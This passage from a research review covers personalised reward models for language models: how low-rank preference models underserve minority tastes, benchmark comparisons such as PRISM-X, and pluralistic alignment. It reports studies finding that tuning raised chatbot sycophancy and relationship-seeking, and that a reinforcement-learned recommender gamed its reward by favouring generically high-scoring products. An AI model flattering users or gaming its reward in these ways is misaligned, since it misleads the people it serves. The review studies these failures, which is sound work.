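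Real data shows a similar pattern for unpopular items. In *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023) applied PCA to data on how often 1,867 users of the music site LastFM had listened to 1,529 artists. Halving the error took an average of 78 components for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. For the singer Claudia Leitte, it took more than 1,000 components to bring the error below 20%, although the total error across all artists fell quickly with the first few.

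Liu and colleagues found a different problem for popular artists. A leading component often described a single artist, so the model reconstructed each user's interest in that artist from the user's own recorded interest. The error is small, but the model can't predict whether someone who has never played the artist would like them. Liu and colleagues prove that if the popular items are sufficiently unrelated and each unpopular item has only a fixed number of fans, then as the number of users grows, PCA ends up predicting zero for every unpopular item and copying the known values for every popular one.

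In a preference table, a comparison that many people feel strongly about could dominate a component in the same way. Liu and colleagues treated missing values as zeros, so the problem is probably less severe for completion methods that fit only the filled cells.

A small number of components also limits which combinations of preferences a model can represent at all. In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023), the score of an item is a weighted sum of d numbers, as in a reward model with d basis functions. For n items, the number of rankings that any choice of user weights can produce is at most

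```
2 × [C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d − 1)]
where N = n(n − 1)/2 − 1
```

and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible rankings. A model with one component can produce only two of them, an order and its reverse. With two components the limit is 90, and with three it is 1,982.

The proof works because each pair of responses divides the space of user weights in two, and each resulting region gives one ranking. The same argument applies to separate comparisons. Six basis functions can produce at most 151 million of the about 10³⁰ possible patterns of preference over 100 comparisons, which is still enough for every annotator in any existing dataset to have a different pattern. But the basis functions are trained to suit most people, so the patterns they can produce may not include the minority's.

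Ohsaka and Togashi also show that ranking popular items above niche ones forces the model to rank other items above the niche ones too. If someone prefers responses A and B to response C, and response D has basis scores halfway between those of A and B, the model must also rank D above C. If length is the only feature, the model can't represent someone who likes one-line answers and thorough ones but dislikes anything in between.

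In experiments with films, songs and consumer products, models with few dimensions recommended mostly popular items. Some models had nearly equal ranking accuracy but differed greatly in how many different items they recommended. When the researchers repeatedly retrained models on responses to the models' own recommendations, the data from low-dimensional models covered a much narrower range of items. A developer who chooses the number of dimensions by average accuracy alone could therefore make minority tastes harder to discover later.

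Unequal data causes further losses. In *Beyond Parity*, Yao and Huang (2017) simulated 400 students rating 300 courses. In the unequal population, 40% were women who disliked science and engineering courses, 10% women who liked them, 40% men who liked them and 10% men who didn't. In some simulations, students were also more likely to rate courses that fit a stereotype of their gender.

A model with two dimensions made unequal errors for women and men, even though every rating reflected the student's real preference. Unequal group sizes caused more unfairness than unequal chances of rating a course, and the two together caused the most. So careful annotation is not enough to protect a minority if too few of its members give feedback, or if they rarely answer the questions on which they differ from the majority.

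### Evidence from reward models

There is less evidence about reward models. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. One contains five people's judgements of Reddit post summaries. The other two are synthetic. P-SOUPS has users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and PersonalLLM uses eight reward models as users.

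Dong and colleagues calculated how often each user agreed with the majority vote and counted anyone below 50% as a minority user. The five people scored between 81% and 87%. The P-SOUPS users scored between 51% and 59%, because their opposing tastes left no consistent majority. Only PersonalLLM had a minority user, user 8, who agreed with the majority 33% of the time.

This test finds opposed minorities but not separate ones. In a large population with the same proportions as the original block example, the ten would agree with the majority vote about 55% of the time. If they shared the majority's preferences on the other comparisons, they would agree 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the majority, because the 90 are indifferent on the last five comparisons and the ten decide the vote on those.

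The results for user 8 were very different from the average for the other seven:

| Method | Users 1–7 | User 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 65% | 40% |
| Pooled model | 77% | 35% |
| Pooled model that also receives a user label | 79% | 36% |
| VPL | 77% | 35% |
| Language model shown three of the user's past choices | 47% | 60% |
| Group preference optimisation, which learns to infer tastes from examples | 71% | 81% |
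| Shared model with a learned list of numbers for each user | 88% | 57% |
| Separate model for each user | 82% | 71% |

The shared model with a learned list for each user was the best for the first seven users, but for user 8 it was 14 points worse than a separate model. Reversing the pooled model's predictions would have been right for user 8 about 65% of the time, which also beats the shared model. A negative weight would have been enough to reverse them, so user 8's poor result doesn't show that the model needed more components.

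These results come from one artificial user, and none of the eight methods represents people as weighted sums of basis reward functions. The results still show that personalisation can raise average accuracy while being much less accurate for a minority user. *PAFO* (2026) reports that three other personalised methods were also substantially less accurate for minority preference styles than for majority ones.

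Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalisation damages other abilities. They started with a reward model that was right 92% of the time on a safety benchmark and 84% on a reasoning benchmark. After they trained separate models on P-SOUPS users, these figures fell to 82% and 77%, a loss they call a "personalization tax". But the pooled model trained on the same data fell further, to 70% and 58%, and it lost more than the separate models when trained on PersonalLLM. The separate models lost nothing when trained on the human judgements. The losses seem to come from further training on synthetic preferences rather than from personalisation, and contradictory judgements may make these losses worse.

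### Comparing with a pooled model and adding components

A pooled model does worse than a low-rank model on opposed minorities, but not always on separate ones. In the block example, the pooled model gives comparisons 21 to 25 a leaning of 0.09, whereas the best rank-one table predicts a tie. A leaning of 0.09 is far too weak for the ten, but it is in the right direction because the other 90 have no preference. If the 90 leaned the other way by just over 0.1, the pooled model would favour the wrong response.

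A model can combine the two by giving everyone a shared score and adding personal components to it. After we subtract each column's average from the block table, the remainder has rank one:

| | Comparisons 1–20 | Comparisons 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 10 people | −0.9 | 0.9 |

One personal component now describes everyone exactly. Its singular value is 15, about twice that of the original component for the ten, because it captures the difference between the groups on all 25 comparisons. But it would still rank below the majority's five splits, whose singular values are about 42.

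Developers can also raise the rank, but *Learning to Recommend Using Non-Uniform Data* (2021) notes that the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to it. For 1,000 annotators and 10,000 comparisons, the minimum rises from 66 exact answers per annotator at rank six to 77 at rank seven and 220 at rank 20. Since higher ranks usually add components from strongest to weakest, a developer may have to collect enough answers to fit many majority tastes before the model captures the minority's.

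### Giving badly served people more weight

Training can instead put more weight on people whose choices it predicts badly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, do this with Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which also represents each person by weights on shared basis functions. MRM learns a starting point from which it can adapt quickly to a new user:

1. Give every training user the same starting weights.
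2. Adjust each user's weights by one step, using 10% of their training comparisons.
3. Measure the loss L on the other 90%.
4. Change the starting weights and the basis functions to reduce the total loss, giving more weight to users with a high L.

The last step uses what Cai and colleagues call the robust personalisation objective. It multiplies each user's loss by

```
1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ)/γ))
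```

Cai and colleagues set τ so that half of the users in each batch count as hard to learn, and they set γ to 0.5. If τ is 0.7, a user with a loss of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.35 and a user with a loss of 1.4 gets 0.80, so well-served users still count, but less. They also tried concentrating on the hardest-to-learn tenth of users, but this reduced overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-served users.

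On PRISM, MRM with two basis functions predicted 64.9% of new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model using the same frozen features. Removing parts of the method shows where the gain came from:

| | All new users | Worst 10% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% | 53.2% |
| Without extra weight for hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% | 52.7% |
| Without the learned starting point | 63.1% | 36.1% | 51.4% |

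The extra weight mattered less than the learned starting point. It raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users by only 0.7 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9 points between random splits of the users.

The figures for the worst-served users are also hard to interpret. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, chance alone would give the worst-served tenth an average accuracy of 37% and the worst-served half 53%, almost exactly the reported results. Ten is plausible because the median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons and the researchers held out half of each person's data. The test therefore doesn't show whether MRM helped people with unusual preferences, or even whether the worst-served tenth had unusual preferences.

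The same problem affects training, because a person can have a high loss through bad luck, careless answers or weak preferences. In the block example, a rank-one model has an average loss of 0.69 per comparison for the ten and 0.60 for the 90. With γ = 0.5 and these averages as the losses, the ten would get only 9% more weight. For a rank-one model fitted by squared error to keep their component, they would need 36 times as much weight. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 0.67 for the ten, because they are indifferent in most comparisons.

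*The Price of Fair PCA* (2018) therefore compares each group's error with the smallest error that a model of the same rank could achieve for that group alone. The difference is the group's loss from sharing components with others. Fair PCA minimizes the largest average loss of any group when choosing the components, which determine whose preferences the model represents. With two groups, the best solution gives both the same average loss.

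In the block example, fair PCA with one component predicts a leaning of 0.8 on all 25 comparisons for each of the 90 and 0.2 for each of the ten. Everyone then has a total squared error of 4, whereas in the ordinary rank-one table the error was 0 for each of the 90 and 5 for each of the ten. Fair PCA therefore reduces the error only slightly for each of the ten, while the total across everyone rises from 50 to 400. A second component would remove the error completely, whereas changing the weights only affects whose preferences are predicted poorly when there are too few components.

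*Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) balances total error against the loss of the worst-off group, so developers can choose how much average accuracy to give up.

### Giving unpopular items more weight

Liu and colleagues put the extra weight on items instead of people. Ordinary PCA finds components that make the reconstructed columns match the original ones as closely as possible. Their method, item-weighted PCA, divides each item's contribution by the length of its column (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This reduces the influence of popular items without making every item equally important.

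The algorithm finds the best solution efficiently. With 32 components, the share of users' held-out items that appeared in their top 20 recommendations was 52% higher than with ordinary PCA on LastFM and 16% higher on the MovieLens film data. Scaling every column to the same length before PCA worked less well, perhaps because it put too much weight on unpopular items.

In the block example, the columns have lengths √90 and √10. Item-weighted PCA gives the two components values of 190 and 16, a ratio of 12 to 1, while ordinary PCA gives them 1,800 and 50, a ratio of 36 to 1. With only one component, item-weighted PCA would still drop the ten. To keep their component, it would need them to care about 60 comparisons instead of 180, so the method helps a minority whose component is close to the cut-off.

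### What each remedy needs to know

Other remedies use information about groups. Yao and Huang add a penalty to the training loss when a model overestimates one group's ratings and underestimates the other's. In their simulation, the penalty reduced this unfairness from 0.65 to 0.25 and the squared error from 0.32 to 0.13. On real film ratings, with viewers grouped by gender, unfairness fell only from 0.234 to 0.223 and the error barely changed. *PAFO* trains specialised reward models for different groups and uses them to train a single personalised model. In its tests, accuracy improved for minority groups without falling for the majority.

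Users can also coordinate to change what a model recommends. Fedorova and colleagues simulated a campaign on the book site Goodreads in which 80% of the readers of popular books also added a little-known book to their shelves. Before the campaign, a language model recommended ten little-known authors' books to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who wanted them. After it, the figure was at least 90% for every author, though each had only 10 to 26 test readers. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. To do the same with preference data, annotators would have to claim preferences they don't have, which could make the model less accurate for them.

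The remedies need different information about the minority:

| Remedy | What developers or users must know |
|---|---|
| More components | No labels, but enough of the minority's answers to estimate its component |
| A separate model for each user | Many answers from every user |
| MRM's robust objective | Each person's prediction error |
| Item-weighted PCA | How much interest each item attracts |
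| Fair PCA and Yao and Huang's penalties | Which group each person belongs to |
| *PAFO* | Which users to group together |
| A campaign by other users | Which items the minority wants |

Group labels help only if they match the differences in taste. Yao and Huang's penalties compare women with men, but the students most likely to miss a suitable recommendation are the women who like science and engineering. If the model underestimates these women's ratings and overestimates other women's by the same total amount, the average for women looks correct. Developers could group annotators by their answers instead, but to find the minority they would first need enough answers to detect its taste.

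## How much real people gain from personalised models

Personalisation improves predictions only where people disagree with one another and are consistent in their own choices, so a model with a component for every taste could still help people very little.

### The room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues call the possible improvement the room for personalisation, which is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the rate at which people agree with themselves. If a pooled model predicts 64% of someone's choices, and that person makes their usual choice 89% of the time, the room for personalisation is 25 percentage points.

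Only part of that gap comes from differences between people. Suppose the best possible pooled model, which predicts the majority's choice on every comparison, would be right 80% of the time. Then 16 of the 25 points come from mistakes that a better pooled model would correct, and only the other nine need personalisation. A personalised model that corrects some of those shared mistakes can appear to have learned about individuals.

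Dong and colleagues' five Reddit annotators did not all agree on 49% of pairs, yet each of them agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. The data doesn't show how often they would repeat their own choices, but Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 90%. If these annotators made their usual choice 90% of the time, a personalised model could beat always predicting the majority's choice by only three to nine percentage points. The possible gain is probably larger, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority and raises their agreement with it, so that even five people flipping coins would each agree with the majority 69% of the time.

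### Predicting real annotators' choices

LoRe, which gives each person a few weights on shared basis functions, beat a pooled model in both of its tests on real people. On Reddit summaries, Bose and colleagues trained it on 20 annotators and then fitted weights for 20 new ones, using 50 comparisons from each. On PRISM, they trained it on 643 participants and tested it on another 643 as well, with about four examples per person. Every method used the same frozen features:

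| | Reddit, 100 examples per training user | Reddit, 150 examples per training user | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 56.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Pooled model | 60.0% | 63.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 62.9% | 63.1% | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 64.5% | 64.1% | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 66.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The Reddit columns show averages over training users and new users. Over all PRISM participants, LoRe scored 71.0% and the pooled model scored 62.5%. Results varied by only about one percentage point between random splits of the data, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

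Oddly, LoRe gained most where it had the fewest answers from each person. It beat the pooled model by 2.4 points with 50 answers from each new Reddit annotator, and by ten points with about four from each new PRISM participant. PRISM participants may disagree more, but four answers can't reveal much about a person. Suppose every comparison depends on a single taste that splits people evenly, with leanings of +1 and −1. A pooled model would be right 50% of the time, a perfect personal model 73%, and a model that infers each person's side from four answers 65%. If the taste mattered in only half of the comparisons, leaving two relevant answers per person, the gain from four answers would fall from 15 points to about five.

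The pooled model was also short of data. It had to learn 4,096 numbers from about 2,470 PRISM examples, or from 3,000 Reddit examples in the larger test. Going from 100 to 150 examples per training user on Reddit improved the pooled model by 3.7 points and LoRe by 0.9, which halved the gap between them. With more data, the gap might shrink further.

Two later evaluations on PRISM found smaller gains. Cai and colleagues also used half of each participant's data for testing, and their method, MRM, beat a pooled model by 0.7 points for new users. Zhang and colleagues, who developed P-GenRM, used data from 720 participants that other researchers had selected as suitable for personalisation. Those researchers had also removed pairs with nearly equal ratings. The pooled model in this comparison was a fine-tuned network with 8 billion parameters:

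| | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scores | 68.1% | 75.9% |

We can't compare LoRe's 71.0% directly with P-GenRM's 65.3% because the participants, pairs and splits differ, so it is safer to compare each method with the pooled model from the same evaluation. By that measure, P-GenRM gained two points on PRISM, or nearly five with averaging, while VPL and PAL did worse than no personalisation.

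*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from a question-and-answer site, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and another that avoided it. Among models with no information about the user, the best score in any subject area was 75.9%. A model that received the list scored 98% to 99%.

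That second figure doesn't measure human consistency, because the pairs were built from the list and none of the people who asked the questions chose between the responses. With one question per user, the benchmark also can't test weights learned from several comparisons. Simple classifiers that saw only features of writing style, such as how often a response used common function words, were right up to 65% of the time, so some of the models' accuracy may have little to do with what users wanted.

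Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned five kinds of reward model, with and without a description of the user based on past activity. The description improved 12 of 15 results for an 8-billion-parameter model. But the best fine-tuned model in every subject area was a 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model without the description.

### Personal weights or a better shared model

A personalised model can beat a pooled one for reasons unrelated to the person, such as a larger network. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled model with 7 billion parameters predicted 64.0% of choices by PRISM participants who were not in its training data, about three points more than a model with 0.5 billion. That difference is larger than P-GenRM's gain on PRISM without averaging scores. P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before scoring and can average many scores to reduce noise, both of which could help it predict anybody's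 choices.

Adding basis functions to LoRe's simplest version makes it more expressive only if people's weights differ. If everyone had the same weights, the basis functions would add up to one linear function of the features, like the pooled model. That function could still be better than the pooled model's, for example because averaging several functions reduces the effect of noise. Giving everyone the average weights would test this, and shuffling the weights between people would test whether the weights are personal. Bose and colleagues don't report either control.

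Shuffling identities is a weaker test than it seems. Suppose people's true weights on one component vary around the average with a variance of 1, and a method estimates each person's weight with an error variance of 1.5. The expected squared errors are:

| Weight used to predict a person's choices | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Their own estimated weight | 1.5 |
| The true average weight | 1.0 |
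| Another person's estimated weight | 3.5 |

Using each person's own weight is far better than using somebody else's, but using the average for everyone would be better still. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) found a similar discrepancy in recommender systems that learn how much weight each user puts on different kinds of information about an item. Swapping weights between users appeared to reduce performance, but personal weights had no consistent advantage over a shared weight in a model of similar capacity.

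Zhang and colleagues ran a test close to swapping participants' histories. On PRISM, P-GenRM was right 65.8% of the time when it averaged eight scores based on the participant's own history. With eight scores based on similar users' histories instead, its accuracy fell to 57.7%, below the pooled model's 63.3%. P-GenRM therefore depends heavily on whose history it receives, but people gain only 2.5 points from it over the pooled model, much less than the eight-point fall.

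Swapping histories has a second problem. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that another user's history differs in subject matter as well as in preferences. If the history of someone who asks about cooking replaces that of someone who asks about religion, predictions could get worse even if both people want the same things from an answer. *Less Is Personal* (2026) deals with this by replacing a user's records with other people's records on similar subjects, matched for length and relevance to the current question.

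*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) has the clearest design for measuring this gain in reward models. It predicts each person's choices using three reward functions, one fitted to that person, one to a randomly chosen other person, and one to the whole population. The paper defines the gain from personalisation relative to the other person's function, but the gain relative to the population's function is closer to what a user would notice. It also includes LoRe as a baseline on the same data.

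### When people judge the responses

Predicting choices more accurately doesn't guarantee better responses. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses to every question. Another language model judged the quality of the chosen responses. The ranking by quality correlated at 0.26 with the ranking by accuracy on their own benchmark, and at 0.09 with the ranking by accuracy on PRISM. With only six models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

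Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 pairs, using basis functions trained on simulated users. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's default answer and a version of it adapted to those weights. Volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 choices were independent, so some volunteers probably gained much more than others.

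The experiment did not test a version adapted to the average volunteer, so we can't tell how much of the 67% win rate depended on knowing the individual. If most people like answers that are a little warmer or more detailed than GPT-4o's, that version would also have won more than half the time.

PRISM-X, the follow-up study by Kirk and colleagues, included this comparison. The 530 returning participants talked to four models without knowing which was which:

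- a generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- a pooled model, which was the generic model tuned on all PRISM participants' choices
- a personalised model, tuned on the same choices with a learned embedding for each participant
- a prompted model, which received either the participant's demographic details or a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o

The personalised model builds each participant's embedding as a weighted sum of shared vectors and places it before the prompt. As with PAL-A's ideal points, the table of embeddings is therefore low-rank, but the table of preferences may not be. PRISM-X tests the broader idea of personalisation from shared components and doesn't directly test LoRe or PReF.

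Each participant took part in four rounds. Three repeated PRISM's subjects, and the fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new. In each round the participant wrote a prompt, saw all four responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10:

| | First choice | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic |
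|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personal training added 1.46 points, but the uncertainty in the other ratings suggests the gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly three points. The difference in first choices was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the difference in which model people ranked first after the conversations was clearly not significant.

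We can compare these results with PReF's 67% by converting the odds of a first choice into head-to-head win rates. The personalised model would beat the generic model 59% of the time, and the pooled model would do so 57% of the time. The personalised model would beat the pooled model only 53% of the time.

Prompting may still work, despite the prompted model's poor result. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small open models and unoptimised prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

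### Why personal training added so little

One possible reason is lack of data. The median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons. If six tastes each decided a sixth of them, the model would have about three relevant answers per taste. Three answers would give 64% of the possible gain if the leanings were +1 and −1, but only 36% if they were half as strong. Barreto and colleagues make the same point about their simulated users, since many combinations of 13 features can explain a few choices. LoRe's accuracy for new users also rose as it received more examples. More data per person would probably help, although the calculation above assumes that the model already knows the six tastes.

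The two-year delay between training and testing seems less important. When participants saw the description of their ideal AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though daily use of language models had risen from 5% to 32%. People's choices could change while their stated preferences stay the same, but pooled training still helped after the same delay.

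Response length explains much of the benefit of tuning, but not why personalisation added little to it. First responses averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic one and 355 for the two tuned models. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose a response. At that rate, length alone would give the tuned models 1.25 times the generic model's odds, compared with the actual figures of 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. Personal training may therefore account for a larger share of the benefit that doesn't come from longer answers.

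A model trained on pooled feedback may also personalise its answers to some extent, because people's prompts contain clues about who they are. If most people who ask how to pray want a religious answer, the model can learn to give one without knowing who is asking. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could explain the small margin if participants returned to their earlier topics. If so, the margin might be larger on emotional wellbeing, which was absent from the training data, but they found no significant difference between topics. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because what the personalised model had learned about individuals may not have carried over to a new topic either. Giving everyone the same prompts would be a better test.

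The remaining possibility is that people's preferences differ less than researchers supposed. The pooled model beat the generic one, even though training on people from 75 countries could have produced a compromise that suited nobody. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that most people's preferences have a good deal in common. Inconsistent answers can't explain the pattern, since they would also have hidden the benefit of pooled training.

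However, the Community Alignment researchers' experiment suggested that PRISM's responses may differ too little to reveal some values. PRISM-X has the same limitation because its personalised model learned from PRISM's comparisons. Its small margin is good evidence of what personalisation adds with PRISM's data, but much weaker evidence of how much people's preferences differ.

### What people reward and what they accept

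Some of the improvement in ratings may not be good for people. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. Tuning raised specificity by 0.46 points, sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50, and relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend, by 0.63. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of each trait, even after adjustment for length.

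Each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity and 1.8 for the other two traits together. The tuned models scored about 6.9 points higher than the other two models on average, so roughly a quarter of their advantage is associated with sycophancy and relationship-seeking. These are correlations, and the traits may not have caused the higher ratings.

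Sycophancy also built up during conversations. When a participant was more flattering or agreeable, the model tended to become more so in its next reply, and vice versa. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophantic AI reduced prosocial behaviour, but their experiment was too short to measure lasting effects. A reward model that learns how much each person values agreement could make sycophancy worse for the people who like agreement most.

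After the experiment, participants rated six sources of information for personalisation on usefulness, comfort and sense of control. Active methods, which use ratings of responses or stated preferences, averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for passive methods. Among the passive methods, participants objected most to using physiological responses and psychological characteristics, while chat history scored well on usefulness but poorly on control.

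Methods that learn from a user's comparisons are more acceptable than methods such as LoCo-RLHF, which rely on personal characteristics. But low-rank models also use other people's answers to infer preferences the user never stated, and some users may find that closer to passive personalisation.

### How simulated users compare with real ones

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic details and their descriptions of their values and ideal AI. In one version, it ranked the models after reading the participant's four conversations, and in the other, after holding its own. The benchmark is the participants' own consistency. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

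| | Matches the participant's first-ranked model | Ranks the first-listed model best | Ranks the last-listed model best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings or rankings | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Simulated user, reading real conversations | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The simulations were much better at reproducing averages. Across all participants, their estimates of the four models' popularity had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the real figures, mostly because of the large differences between tuned, generic and prompted models. The difference that matters for personalisation, between the pooled and personalised models, is small, and the version given real conversations wrongly ranked the pooled model higher.

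Simulated users also favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users were more alike than the real ones, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing, and they often repeated phrases from their profiles.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' PRISM results, simulated participants preferred prompted responses to non-personalised ones 62% of the time, and PReF's responses 77% of the time after five answers. In PRISM-X, real participants liked the prompted model less than the generic one. Simulation may not be the only reason for this reversal, because the two studies also used different models and prompts.

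Simulated users can also exaggerate how much there is to gain from personalisation, because many of them never contradict themselves. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, LoRe beat the pooled model by 7.4 points (93.8% to 86.4%) when the population was most varied. No method could reach 93.8% on real people who make their usual choice only 89% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues tested a common but simple way of simulating people. Newer methods that train simulators on real behaviour may do better, but until someone checks those simulators against individual choices, we can't use results on simulated users to judge how much real people would gain, or whether personal training would beat pooled training.

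## From individual rewards to decisions for many people

Developers can use estimated rewards to tailor answers to one person, and also to choose outputs that reach many people at once, such as a chatbot's default style or a fact-check under a public post. In the second case, a single choice has to serve people who want different things.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

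- Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer. A response would cover expanding the streets broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping things as they are.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a given perspective, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers should split the same way.

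Developers can use a completed preference table in three ways. To steer a model towards one person, they apply that person's user weights, a form of personalisation that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts as steerable pluralism. To match a population, they can pick a person at random for each answer and generate what that person would prefer. To cover a range of views, they can choose several responses so that everyone likes at least one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several viewpoints.

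Overton pluralism is the hardest form of pluralism to get from preference data. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a sizeable part of the population agrees with it. Comparisons record only which response someone liked better, and people can dislike an answer they consider reasonable.

Distributional pluralism requires developers to specify which population the model should match, and the model will repeat any harmful opinions common in that population. Wu and Bodhwani also show that an accurate overall prediction can hide large errors about individual groups. Suppose two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still correctly predicts 50% overall. Developers who have a row for each person can catch this error by checking each group separately.

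### Generating for one person

Suppose a chatbot has drafted three replies to a prompt, and two basis functions measure how much briefer and more formal each one is than the default reply. With the same weights as before (2 and −1 for Ana, −1 and 1 for Ben, 1 and 2 for Chloe), the scores relative to the default are:

| | Brief reply | Balanced reply | Formal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brevity | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
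| Extra formality | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ana | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

For personal use, the chatbot sends each person the reply that scores highest for them. Ana gets the brief one, and Ben and Chloe get the formal one. The basis functions need to score each draft only once, whoever is asking. But this method can only choose among the drafts, so it fails if none of them suits the user.

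Tuning the language model removes that limit. If P₀ is the original model and β sets the penalty for departing from it, the ideal model for person i produces response a with probability

```
P(a | x, i)  ∝  P₀(a | x) × exp(w(i, 1) R₁(x, a) / β) × … × exp(w(i, B) R_B(x, a) / β)
```

Each basis function contributes its own factor, and a user's weights determine how much each factor matters. Developers can therefore approximate a separate model for every user by combining a few language models, each tuned on one basis function.

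### Training on personal scores

Another option is to train one language model for everybody, giving it information about each user and rewarding it with that user's estimated score for its output. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* that training this way can undo much of the personalisation.

The language model recommended Amazon products, and its rewards came from SASRec, a recommender trained on many people's purchase histories. SASRec multiplies a list of numbers for the user's history by a list for the product, so its table of scores is also low-rank. When SASRec ranked 7,819 beauty products for 15,750 users, 3,407 different products came first for at least one user. The language model put 1,317 different products first before reinforcement learning and only 837 after it. The share of users whose next purchase appeared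 in the model's top ten fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%, so this measure of accuracy barely reflected the loss of variety.

To find out why, the researchers split each score into the product's average score across users and the current user's deviation from that average. They then trained models on different versions of the reward and counted the products that came first for at least one user:

| Reward | Beauty | Sports |
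|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 840 |
| Full score | 837 | 169 |
| Product's average only | 32 | 15 |
| Deviation from the average | 1,830 | 699 |
| Deviation, rescaled for each product | 1,915 | 1,652 |

The average adds the same reward for every user, so a model can earn it by recommending generally high-scoring products without learning individual preferences. Li, Li and colleagues call the average a contributor to the problem because their tests don't measure how much of the original loss it caused. Subtracting the average lowered the share of users whose next purchase appeared in these models' top ten recommendations from 8.4% to 8.1% for beauty products, and raised it from 4.2% to 4.3% for sports products.

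A chatbot trained on personal rewards could take the same shortcut by learning whatever raises almost everyone's score, such as giving longer answers. Subtracting the entire shared part of its reward would also remove people's common preference for correct answers, so a partial reduction may work better. In the product experiment, the number of different recommendations rose steadily as the researchers reduced the weight on the average.

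### A few models for groups of similar people

Developers can train a few models and assign each person to one of them, rather than training one model for everyone or one for each person. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to do this in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. First, somebody has to check every model before release. In the United States, for example, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be impractical to repeat for each wearer. Second, one person's few, noisy answers are a poor basis for training a model.

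In their method, PREC, people label short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. It then works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. This gives a useful description of movement without using any labels.
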